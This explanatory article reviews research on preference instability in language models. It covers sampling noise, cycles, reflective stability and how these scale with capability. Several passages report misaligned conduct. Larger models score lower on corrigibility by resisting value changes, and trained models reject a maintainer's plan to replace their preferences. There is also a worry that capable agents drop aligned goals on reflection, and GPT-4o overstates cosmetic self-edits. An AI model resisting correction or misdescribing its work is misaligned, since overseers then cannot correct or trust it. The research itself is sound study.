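# Preference Instability in Large Language Models: Does It Grow with Scale, and How Can It Be Measured?

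## What does it mean for a language model's preferences to be unstable?

Preference instability is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make contradictory choices between options. A model that picks a library over a park in one conversation may pick the park in the next, or switch when the order of the two is reversed. Researchers study these choices to find out what a model would favour in a decision that matters. Some find that the contradictions fade as models become larger and more capable, others find no trend, and a few find that they increase. Much of the disagreement arises because different papers use "instability" to mean quite different behaviour.

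### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model samples one. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model continuing the text "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The software adds the sampled token to the text, and the model computes probabilities for the next one.

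This draw, called sampling, is the simplest reason one prompt yields different answers. Suppose a model has to reply with "A" or "B" and assigns a 60% probability to A. Over a hundred tries, about forty replies will be B, even though the model hasn't changed between tries.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature τ, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ). The probabilities stay the same at τ = 1, while lower temperatures widen the gaps between them and higher temperatures narrow those gaps. The 60% in the example becomes 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0 the software takes the likeliest token, so a model that gives A a 60% probability answers A every time. How decisive a model looks therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose.

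A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When the company rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

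### Preferences, rankings and cycles

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" in an "as if" sense, meaning that the model behaves as if its choices came from an ordering of the options. They make no claim about the mechanism inside the model, and nothing in this field requires a model to feel anything. In this sense, a model prefers the library to the park if it picks the library more often than not when offered both.

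Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, which are prompts that show two options and require the model to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, a study that much of the later work responds to, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two states of the world, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. They ask each question several times, with the options in both orders, and pool the answers. An option's win rate is the share of trials in which the model picks it, and a model is more decisive the further its win rates are from 50%.

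Pooling the two orders removes a bias from the win rate, but it also hides that bias. If a model always replies "A", whichever option A is, the library wins every trial in one order and loses every trial in the other, so its pooled win rate is 50%. A model with no leaning either way would produce the same rate.

Suppose a town can afford one new project and the model has to choose among three. It picks the library over the park in 80% of trials, the park over the pool in 70%, and the library over the pool in 90%. These choices satisfy transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function can therefore represent them by giving each option a number, with the preferred option always getting the higher one, such as 3 for the library, 2 for the park and 1 for the pool. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work equally well because only their order matters.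 Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are transitive and also complete, which means that for any two options the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent.

If one figure changed, so that the pool beat the library in 65% of trials, the model would have a preference cycle. No three numbers could then represent its preferences, because the library would need a higher number than the park, the park a higher number than the pool, and the pool a higher number than the library.

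Real models produce such cycles. Chawla and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, a series of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but then the old woman rather than the athlete. A short run of trials can show a cycle by chance, so researchers check their data against random utility models, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent random noise.

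Philosophers have a standard argument that cyclic preferences can cost the chooser money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it with a dean offering three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title outweighs the extra $500, but she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

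Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats this simple version, since she can stop at C if she knows that the second swap will lead to the third. He answers by rearranging the offers. The dean first asks her to pay to settle contract A on the spot. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A, so refusing B means getting C. She likes B better than C, so she would take B, and refusing to pay therefore means getting B. She likes A better than B even after paying, so she pays, although she could have had A for free by refusing all three offers.

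The argument assumes that her preferences stay the same from one offer to the next. It therefore applies to a model whose preferences form a stable cycle, but much less clearly to one whose answers vary from sample to sample.

### Six kinds of instability

A cycle is only one way for preferences to be unstable. The town's three projects can illustrate the others too.

| Kind | What it is | Invented example |
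|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Different answers to exactly the same prompt | In ten identical trials the model picks the library seven times and the park three times |
| Prompt sensitivity | Different answers when wording, labels or option order change but the meaning does not | The model picks the library when the library comes first, and the park when the park does |
| Context dependence | Different choices when the surrounding task or conversation changes | The model picks the library while drafting a newspaper column and the park while drafting a video script |
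| Structural incoherence | A pattern of choices that no single ranking can produce | Library over park, park over pool, pool over library |
| Reflective instability | A disposition to change one's preferences on examining them explicitly | When the user points out the cycle, the model opts to drop its preference for the pool over the library |
| Gap between stated and revealed preference | A mismatch between the preference a model professes and the one its choices or actions imply | The model names the library as its favourite, then puts most of a budget into the pool |

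Sampling noise and structural incoherence can each occur without the other. Suppose a model prefers the library to the park in 60% of trials, the park to the pool in 60%, and the library to the pool in 65%. Its answers often contradict each other, but one ranking describes them well. Another model might answer each question the same way every time and still have cyclic preferences, choosing the library over the park, the park over the pool, and the pool over the library. More trials help with the noisy model because averaging reveals the ranking, but they only confirm the cycle in the other. Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than its individual responses are. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives one sampled response, so a model whose ranking looks steady in aggregate may still give different people different advice.

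Prompt sensitivity is harder to separate from context dependence. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by whether the task changes. Rewording a question or reordering its options leaves the task the same, whereas asking for the same choice as part of a news article or a school essay changes it. Studies of forced choice had mostly tested rewording and reordering. Trhlik and colleagues tested both kinds of change and found that changing the task affected the choices far more than rewording did. They also cite a document that Anthropic published alongside one of its models, which reports that preferences shifted depending on who asked and how.

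An answer that flips because an option moved from first place to second is hard to defend. Changing an answer when the task changes can be reasonable, since an essay and a video script may call for different choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares stated and revealed preferences in GPT and Gemini models, does not treat sensitivity to context as a fault in itself. This sensitivity may be an advantage where a model has to adapt, but a liability in something like legal judgment.

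Unlike the other kinds of instability, reflective instability concerns what a model would do about its own preferences. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, call an agent's preferences unstable if the agent would choose to modify them after examining them. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4, which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion. They then searched the answers for cycles and asked each model whether it wanted to keep or remove a given cycle. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles, and it chose to remove them every time under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did not. GPT-4 was therefore more stable as measured by its number of cycles, but less stable as measured by its readiness to revise its preferences. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but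 these results show that a claim that one model is "more stable" than another needs to specify the kind of stability.

*Utility Engineering* gives an example of a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring the people of one country to those of another when asked outright, while its many forced choices imply a definite order among countries. The two labels are hard to apply here. Mazeika and colleagues class forced choices as stated preferences because the prompt explicitly asks for a preference, but the order of countries can only be inferred from those choices.

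Several papers from 2026 use "preference instability", or a similar term, in other senses. Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, use it to describe how a model moves away from the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when more plausible wrong answers are listed with it. Their method replaces the model's first pick with "none of the options" and asks again. If the model now picks another answer, a final question offers only its two picks. A forced choice between two options cannot show this effect, because it has no third option to add or remove.

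*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models, which stand in for human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. It calls a reward model unstable if the model ranks the better of two answers first, then reverses the ranking after a change that leaves the substance of the answers intact. In one example, the change added a warning to the end of the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a note to the end of the worse one calling it helpful and safe. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) studies models that sort a list of candidates, and measures how much the probability of one candidate ranking above another changes when the two swap places in the input. Both papers describe prompt sensitivity. The reward-model and multiple-choice papers also assume a right answer, so their instability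 is a kind of error, whereas there is no right answer when choosing between a library and a park.

### Scale and capability

Scale also differs from capability. Scale is the size of a model, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or of its training, measured by the amount of text and computation used. Capability is how well the model performs on tests. The two usually rise together, as Barolo explains, but a model can become more capable without gaining parameters. In distillation, a small model is trained on a large model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its flagship model to train models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which kept much of the original's ability to reason. A reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, can also raise test scores without adding parameters.

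Papers on preferences often blur the distinction between a model's size and its capability. Mazeika and colleagues write that coherence increases with "scale", but their charts largely plot it against accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the trend they found is in capability. A larger model can be less coherent than a smaller one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that GPT-5.4-Mini made more coherent choices than the larger GPT-5.4, and suggest that distillation may be the reason.

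### Why stability matters to an evaluator

Ajayi and colleagues argue that to trust another agent, we need its values to be reasonable and coherent enough that its choice in one situation helps predict its choice in the next. Anyone who tests a model before release depends on the second condition, because the test covers thousands of choices and the model will make many more that nobody checks.

Some kinds of instability are harder for an evaluator to handle than others. Sampling noise requires extra trials. Prompt sensitivity requires testing many wordings and both option orders, and reporting how much the answers varied as well as their average. Context dependence is worse, because no set of test tasks covers everything people will use a model for, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that safety guarantees from one framing give limited assurance in another. If the preferences form a cycle,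 there is no single ranking to report.

A stable preference can still be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices to calculate exchange rates between human lives, and found that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These choices were consistent enough for this calculation, whereas random choices would have yielded no meaningful exchange rate.

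## Where does the claim that instability grows with capability come from?

The claim comes mainly from a 2024 paper by Lucassen and colleagues, whose abstract links increases in scale and capability to an increase in "preference instability". Its preference experiment compared only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so the paper is best treated as historical evidence. Even for those two models, half of the evidence suggests that instability decreased with capability.

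### Why better planning might undermine alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Lucassen and colleagues asked whether alignment also needs to be reflectively stable, meaning the AI would keep those goals if it could change them. Common training methods don't aim for this. They make a model behave well in most conversations but don't determine what it would conclude if it thought hard about its goals. In a blog post from February 2024, Lucassen called the result "unreflective alignment". He thought this was probably the more promising approach, because an AI that will never let anyone change its goals needs exactly the right ones from the start.

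The worry starts with how an agent plans a long task. The agent holds a stack of goals, from the broadest down to the immediate step. A software agent might rewrite a function to speed up a program, and speed up the program to satisfy its user. If rewriting the function doesn't help, the agent should return to the goal of speeding up the program and look for another way. Lucassen and colleagues call this stepping back. An agent that never stepped back would follow its first idea to the end, but it would get nothing done if it stepped back all the time.

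Lucassen and colleagues call their rule for when to step back the Counterfactual Priority Change criterion. An agent should step back if replanning from some goal in its stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back too early wastes time working out the same plan again, while stepping back too late wastes time on a plan the agent is going to abandon anyway. The researchers don't expect real agents to replan from every level before every action, which would be slow, but they predict that agents will follow the criterion more closely as they become more capable.

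The criterion applies even to an agent's broadest goal. Suppose that goal is to do what its developers want, but the agent would drop it if it ever examined it. Planning afresh from that point would change what the agent does next, so the agent reconsiders the goal and loses its alignment, using the same skill that got it out of a dead end in the code. Lucassen expected the skill to generalise this far because agents would practise it on small problems of every kind.

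To show how reflection might change a model's goals, Lucassen imagined giving GPT-4 a thousand thought experiments in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, and asking it to think until its values were stable. He expected GPT-4 to refuse many of the choices. If someone could force it to choose, he expected its conclusions to seem strange to people and to depend on quirks in how it had learned to recognise the three qualities.

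Lucassen was unsure of the argument himself. It requires four premises to all be true, and it relies on intuitions about what a capable AI must be like, which have a poor track record. Humans also look like a counterexample, because they step back well enough to do research but are notoriously bad at asking whether their larger projects still make sense. One commenter replied that most people's life plans rarely fail badly enough to raise the question, whereas an AI doing difficult research would fail often. Lucassen agreed that this significantly weakened the comparison. He still thought developers might manage the risk by training agents to recover quickly from recent, low-level mistakes, while treating quick reconsideration of their broadest goals as a dangerous capability.

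### Two tests of stepping back

The first experiment used quadratic equations that have no easy factors. Lucassen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to start by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. GPT-4 then read the solutions and marked where each switch occurred, with 98.5% accuracy on a test set with known answers. The researchers also cut the solutions off at intervals and asked the model that wrote them whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would answer yes at the point where it had switched and no everywhere else.

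The other experiment, which also included GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, was a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem where a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide when to give up on one. Lucassen and colleagues concluded that stepping back in line with the criterion increased with scale and capability. But both tasks are very different from the worry about preference instability, because a model that has been told to change its method of solving an equation if necessary can do so without questioning why it is solving equations.

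### The Dominion experiment

The experiment on preferences used Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to build their decks. Lucassen and colleagues drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked about each of the 15 pairs in a set in both orders, which makes 30 questions per set. They ran the models at temperature 0, so sampling noise had almost no effect on the answers.

They also checked the models on pairs in which one card is strictly better, meaning it does everything the other does and more. A model that gets these pairs wrong doesn't understand the cards, so any cycles in its other answers may come from ignorance of the game.

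GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo but more readily removed them when asked. The abstract's claim of "preference instability" is based on the second finding.

The drop in the number of cycles supports the view that instability falls with capability, since a model with fewer contradictory preferences has less to revise on reflection. Later studies also found that more capable models were more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that coherence increased with capability across 20 models.

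Readiness to revise is also a poor measure of how much a model would revise. Suppose one model has 20 cycles and removes 70% of them, while another has two and removes both. The second model is more willing to change its preferences, but it makes two changes and the first makes 14. To predict how much reflection will change a model, an evaluator needs to know both how many cycles the model has and what share it would remove.

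### Does removing a cycle show unstable values?

Comparing only two models cannot separate the effect of capability from everything else that differed between them, such as their training data and the feedback they received. GPT-4 also scored 100%, so this version of the test could not detect a further increase in later models.

The choice of Dominion creates a different problem. Players want a card because it helps them win, so a cycle in their preferences among cards is usually a mistake about strategy. A player who corrects it changes a belief about how to win but keeps the same goal. The worry is about an agent's broadest goals, and an agent that readily fixes its tactics may be just as attached to those as one that doesn't.

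The question may also have suggested the expected answer. Economics textbooks describe cyclic preferences as irrational, and GPT-4's training data surely included more than one explanation of why. When a user points out a cycle and asks whether to keep it, a model trained on such explanations can give the expected reply even if it has no tendency to re-examine its preferences unprompted. A stronger test would let the model find the contradiction itself, then repeat the original choices in a new conversation to see whether its answers had changed.

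The order of the cards may also have affected the count of cycles. Depending on how the count treats pairs whose answers flip when the order is swapped, some of the difference between the models could come from prompt sensitivity, with GPT-3.5-turbo reacting more to a card's position than to the card itself.

### Counting the preferences that would have to change

A count of cycles can badly misstate how incoherent a model is, because one odd preference can create many cycles. Lucassen and colleagues considered a better measure, the minimum number of preferences a model would have to reverse to remove every cycle. They set it aside because it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But their sets had only six cards, which gives 720 possible orderings, and a computer can check all of them almost instantly.

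For each of the 720 orderings, the method counts the pairs in which the model prefers the lower-placed card. This is the number of preferences that would have to change for the ordering to describe the model. The result is the smallest of these counts.

Suppose a model compares every pair of six cards, A to F, and prefers the earlier letter each time, except that it prefers F to A. The ordering A, B, C, D, E, F conflicts with one of its 15 preferences. The ordering F, A, B, C, D, E fits the preference for F over A but conflicts with four others, because the model prefers B, C, D and E to F. The minimum number of conflicts is one, because the preferences contain a cycle and no ordering can satisfy them all.

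Suppose another model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also prefers D to E, E to F and F to D, and it prefers any of the first three cards to any of the last three. Every ordering conflicts with at least one preference in each trio. The alphabetical ordering conflicts with exactly two, C over A and F over D, so the minimum is two.

| Invented model | Cycles of any length | Minimum reversals |
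|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical, except F over A | 15 | 1 |
| Two separate trios, each with a cycle | 2 | 2 |

The alphabetical model has 15 cycles because a cycle can run from A through one or more of B, C, D and E to F, then back to A. By cycle count, it is by far the less coherent of the two models, although reversing a single preference would give it a perfect ranking. The worry is about how much a model would change if it made its preferences consistent, and the minimum number of reversals is closer to measuring that. For the 50 Dominion sets, the calculation would mean checking 36,000 orderings per model. The difficulty Lucassen and colleagues had in mind is real for large collections, since even 20 options have more than two quintillion orderings.

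### Do larger models accept having their preferences reversed?

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues studied a different kind of change by testing how corrigible models are, meaning how willing they are to accept changes to their values. For a pair of outcomes, they described a future in which the model's preference between the two had flipped, then offered that future as an option in further forced choices. This let them estimate a utility for each flip.

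Mazeika and colleagues measured the severity of a preference flip by the gap between the utilities the model originally assigned to the two outcomes. If a model gives the library a utility of 3, the park 2 and the pool 0, coming to prefer the park to the library has a severity of 1, and coming to prefer the pool to the library has a severity of 3. The corrigibility score is the correlation between the severity of the flips and the utility the model assigns to them. A low score means the model tends to assign lower utility to more severe flips. They found that the score fell as models became larger.

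One model could easily show both this tendency and GPT-4's readiness to remove cycles, though the two seem to clash. Removing a cycle of three options requires giving up one preference, often a weak one, and leaves the model with a ranking it can act on. A severe flip overturns one of the model's strongest preferences without resolving any contradiction. An agent that cared about its overall ranking would have reason to remove the cycle and reject the flip. As models get larger, they might therefore become more willing to remove cycles and less willing to give up their strongest preferences.

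The corrigibility score also calls for caution. The outcomes in the study ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so some severe flips would leave a model preferring disasters to gifts. A model could reject such a future because the new preference would be terrible, and still accept correction of a preference that was bad to begin with. Measurement error could also account for part of the trend. If a small model's utilities are mostly noise, its score will be near zero whether or not it objects to severe flips, while a larger model's clearer utilities will make any objection easier to detect. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

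Training can change this kind of resistance while size stays the same. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on statements about what a model's "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that "I" referred to its preferences, whatever those were, and that changing them would produce a different individual. They filtered out any statement that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They then described a maintainer's proposal to replace the model's preferences with a different set without affecting its performance, and asked the model to approve or reject it.

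The trained versions rejected the plan more often than the original models, by an average of 24 percentage points. But when a maintainer proposed to shut them down and give their work to an identical copy, they approved 84% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models, so they weren't more protective of themselves in general. They protected their preferences, which would survive in the copy. If large and small models also differ in how they learned to describe themselves, a researcher comparing them could easily mistake this effect for one of scale.

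### Do models revise their preferences when they reflect?

The worry now extends beyond the models that Lucassen and colleagues tested. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* raises it again for a future agent that thinks a great deal during long tasks. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* doesn't treat drifting values as a real problem in current models, but argues that researchers can already use those models to work out how to measure it.

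One later experiment comes close to the missing test, in which the model has to find the contradiction itself. The 2026 blog post *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes giving five models identities through their system prompts. Some identities contained planted contradictions, such as claiming solidarity with other copies of the model while describing those copies as strangers. Each model then rated how much it would like to switch to various other identities or keep the one it had. In 36 of 48 setups with a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest rating on average across the models.

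GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, the less capable models in the group, accounted for most of this. They preferred their assigned identity in every setup, and GPT-4o rarely mentioned that anything was wrong with it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions and was much less likely to favour the identity containing them. As with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the more capable models were more likely to reject a contradiction. But Opus 4.6 sometimes defended its contradictory identity, once arguing that the contradictions were "productive". So a model that notices a contradiction doesn't always reject it, although GPT-4's perfect score with the cards might suggest that it does. The experiment ran the Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.2 at its lowest reasoning setting, so it doesn't show what longer reflection would do.

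Two other studies tested whether models give steadier answers when asked to think for longer. *Think Again!* surveyed models' preferences, opinions and beliefs, and found that reasoning and self-reflection brought only limited gains in reliability, neutrality and consistency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable. The gains would probably be larger if reflection strongly pushed models towards one consistent set of values. This evidence is indirect, because neither study asked the models whether they wanted different preferences.

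In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, which it could revise and test in trial conversations until it declared that it was finished. Across 54 runs, some with no goal and others with the goal of becoming happier or better, the two Claude models always stopped on their own, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini-3 Pro, released at about the same time as the Claude models, stopped in only 22%.

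The models that kept revising did not adopt new values. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six, and they persisted in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions. Much of the rewriting in that run was cosmetic. Between versions 49 and 50, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", but described the result as a remarkable evolution. The study examined the text of the prompts, not how the models behaved under them, so it could have missed a change in behaviour. Still, a model can clearly keep revising itself without changing the values it professes, so the number of revisions would be a poor measure of reflective instability.

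## Do larger models' choices fit a single ranking better?

Larger models' choices did fit a single ranking better in the main study of this question. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 language models and found that the choices of more capable models formed fewer cycles and were easier to predict from a single ranking. The reason is less clear. Models' preferences could become more coherent as they improve, or models could have a ranking all along and give answers that become less noisy around it.

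### Ranking 500 outcomes

The study used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some outcomes would affect the model, such as "You become a fry cook at McDonald's", and others would affect the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. The study tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters.

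Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, would take about 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total, and chose them adaptively. They started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and estimated a utility for every outcome from the answers. They then added pairs in batches of up to 500, updating the estimates after each one. They favoured pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Comparing outcomes with very different utilities reveals little about either.

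To test the final estimates, Mazeika and colleagues used other pairs, which they drew at random and kept out of the fitting.

### From win rates to utilities

The estimates come from a random utility model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how far the utility strays from its average. In each comparison, both options get a random utility from their own bell curve, and the higher one wins. The probability of choosing x over y is

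P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

Suppose the library has a mean of 1, the park has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the library wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If each variance were 2, the square root of their sum would be 2, and the library would win with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, even though the means are the same.

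The formula also predicts choices between untested pairs. If a pool has a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.5, the park should beat it 84% of the time and the library should beat it 98% of the time. If the pool instead beat the library in most trials, the three options would form a cycle, which no set of means can fit. Poor predictions on new pairs can therefore be a sign of structural incoherence, but they can also mean that the answers were too noisy for good estimates. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

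Bradley and Terry's model, the other common one, gives each option a score but no variance of its own. The probability of choosing x over y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's score minus y's, so a gap of 1 gives 73%. Thurstone's model is more flexible because it allows a language model's choices to be less consistent for some outcomes than for others. In both models, the win rates determine the relative size of the gaps between options as well as their order. The size of the gaps matters for gambles, where a chooser has to weigh how much better one prize is than another.

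### What changed with capability

Mazeika and colleagues compared several measures with each model's score on the MMLU exam. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 means the points on the chart fall on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average share of replies that went to the more popular option in a pair | 0.87 |
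| Cycles | Probability that three options form a cycle, on a logarithmic scale | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities | Share of new pairs in which the utilities predict the winner | 0.76 |
| Error on gambles with stated odds | Gap between a gamble's utility and the average utility of its prizes | −0.87 |
| Error on gambles with unstated odds | The same gap when the model has to judge the odds | −0.68 |
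| Free-form choices | How often an open-ended answer is the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |

For comparison, the researchers simulated a responder that picks A or B at random. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of its choices, compared with 92.0% of GPT-4o's. Its decisiveness was 58.7%, compared with GPT-4o's 90.3%. The random responder scores above 50% because 20 coin flips usually split unevenly, so one option comes out ahead by luck.

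The paper gives a cycle probability under 1% for the largest models, but the figure for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, works out at about 2.5%. Both are far below the random responder's rate of about 33%.

The gambles test the expected-utility rule, under which a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their odds. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. Thurstone's model doesn't guarantee this, because it estimates the gaps between utilities from how much the answers vary, not from attitudes to risk. The gambles' fitted utilities came closer to their expected utilities in more capable models, which is some of the better evidence that the fitted numbers are meaningful. However, a model that handles percentages badly will misjudge a gamble even if its preferences are coherent,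 so part of this trend probably reflects better arithmetic. The gambles with unstated odds, such as one that depends on a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, require knowledge of politics instead.

A related test used 20 scenarios in which one state leads to another. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If a model values hard work for its results, the utility it assigns to hard work should reflect those odds. More capable models deviated less from the utilities the odds implied (the correlation between capability and error was −0.56). With unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the error was much higher and the trend disappeared. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models value some outcomes as means to an end. But a model that rated hard work as good and idleness as bad, regardless of their results,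 would also fit the realistic odds better than the unrealistic ones.

For the free-form test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would rescue if a particular museum caught fire. They then checked whether its answer was the painting with the highest utility in its forced choices. The largest models matched over 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched 36.6% of the time. This measure is valuable because it is the only one in the table that goes beyond choosing between A and B, but it still depends on the fitted utilities. If a small model's utilities are mostly noise, its top-ranked painting will be close to arbitrary, and its open answers will rarely match.

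All these correlations could come partly from the question format, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. A model that struggles to connect a letter with the text beside it will get a low MMLU score and also give erratic answers to forced choices. Many of the 23 models also belong to the same few families, such as Llama and Qwen, and share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than 23 unrelated models would.

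### How well the results held up

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure with superficial changes to the prompt. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the capitalization and spacing, rephrased the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long records of software work. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99.

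These checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they support the utilities of those two models but can't show whether larger models are more robust than smaller ones. A high correlation across many outcomes can also hide changes among close ones. If a model always puts falling poverty near the top and an asteroid strike near the bottom, dozens of outcomes in the middle can swap places with their neighbours without affecting the correlation much. The software records were also unrelated to the choices. Trhlik and colleagues later used the same kind of fitted utilities to test what happens when the choice is part of a different task.

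### When a model always picks A

Option order had a larger effect. On the pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. When an LLM always picks A, averaging the two orders gives both options a 50% win rate, which is also what Thurstone's model predicts for two options with equal means.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right result, because always picking A is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o picked A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picked the car in both. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices between new pairs of options across many models.

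In the example, order matters most when two options are close in value. A simple bias towards A would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the model is indifferent between them. Suppose a model mildly prefers the library, so that the fraction inside Φ is 0.5 and the library would win 69% of trials if order had no influence. Now suppose a bias towards A adds 2 to that fraction when the library is A and subtracts 2 when it is B. The library then wins 99% of trials as A and 7% as B. The average is 53%, which makes the model look almost indifferent despite its preference. Averaging would improve the fit here too, since the bias cancels out.

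The researchers report that order effects become rarer as models grow, so some of the rise in decisiveness reflects lower prompt sensitivity. If a small model's answers depended more on the order of the options, it would appear less decisive than a large model even if their preferences were equally strong.

Adding a neutral option is a more direct way to detect indifference. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added one in *Randomness, Not Representation*, they could no longer reproduce the high-level finding of Mazeika and colleagues about preferences between countries. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a lopsided win rate. Someone who has to choose between two nearly identical mugs might take the blue one every time without caring much which they get. A win rate of 90% therefore shows that a model reliably favours an option, but not that the preference is strong.

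### How noise alone produces cycles

A model whose preferences form a single ranking will still produce cycles if its answers are noisy, and it will produce fewer as the noise falls. Fewer cycles therefore don't necessarily mean that a model's preferences have become better organised.

Suppose a model ranks the library above the park and the park above the pool. Each of its three answers agrees with this ranking with probability p, independently of the others. Its answers can form a cycle in two ways:

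- It picks the library over the park and the park over the pool, as the ranking implies, but then the pool over the library. The probability is p × p × (1 − p).
- It picks the park over the library and the pool over the park, against the ranking, but then the library over the pool. The probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p.

Adding the two gives p(1 − p) × (p + 1 − p), which is p(1 − p).

| Answers that agree with the ranking | Probability of a cycle |
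|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

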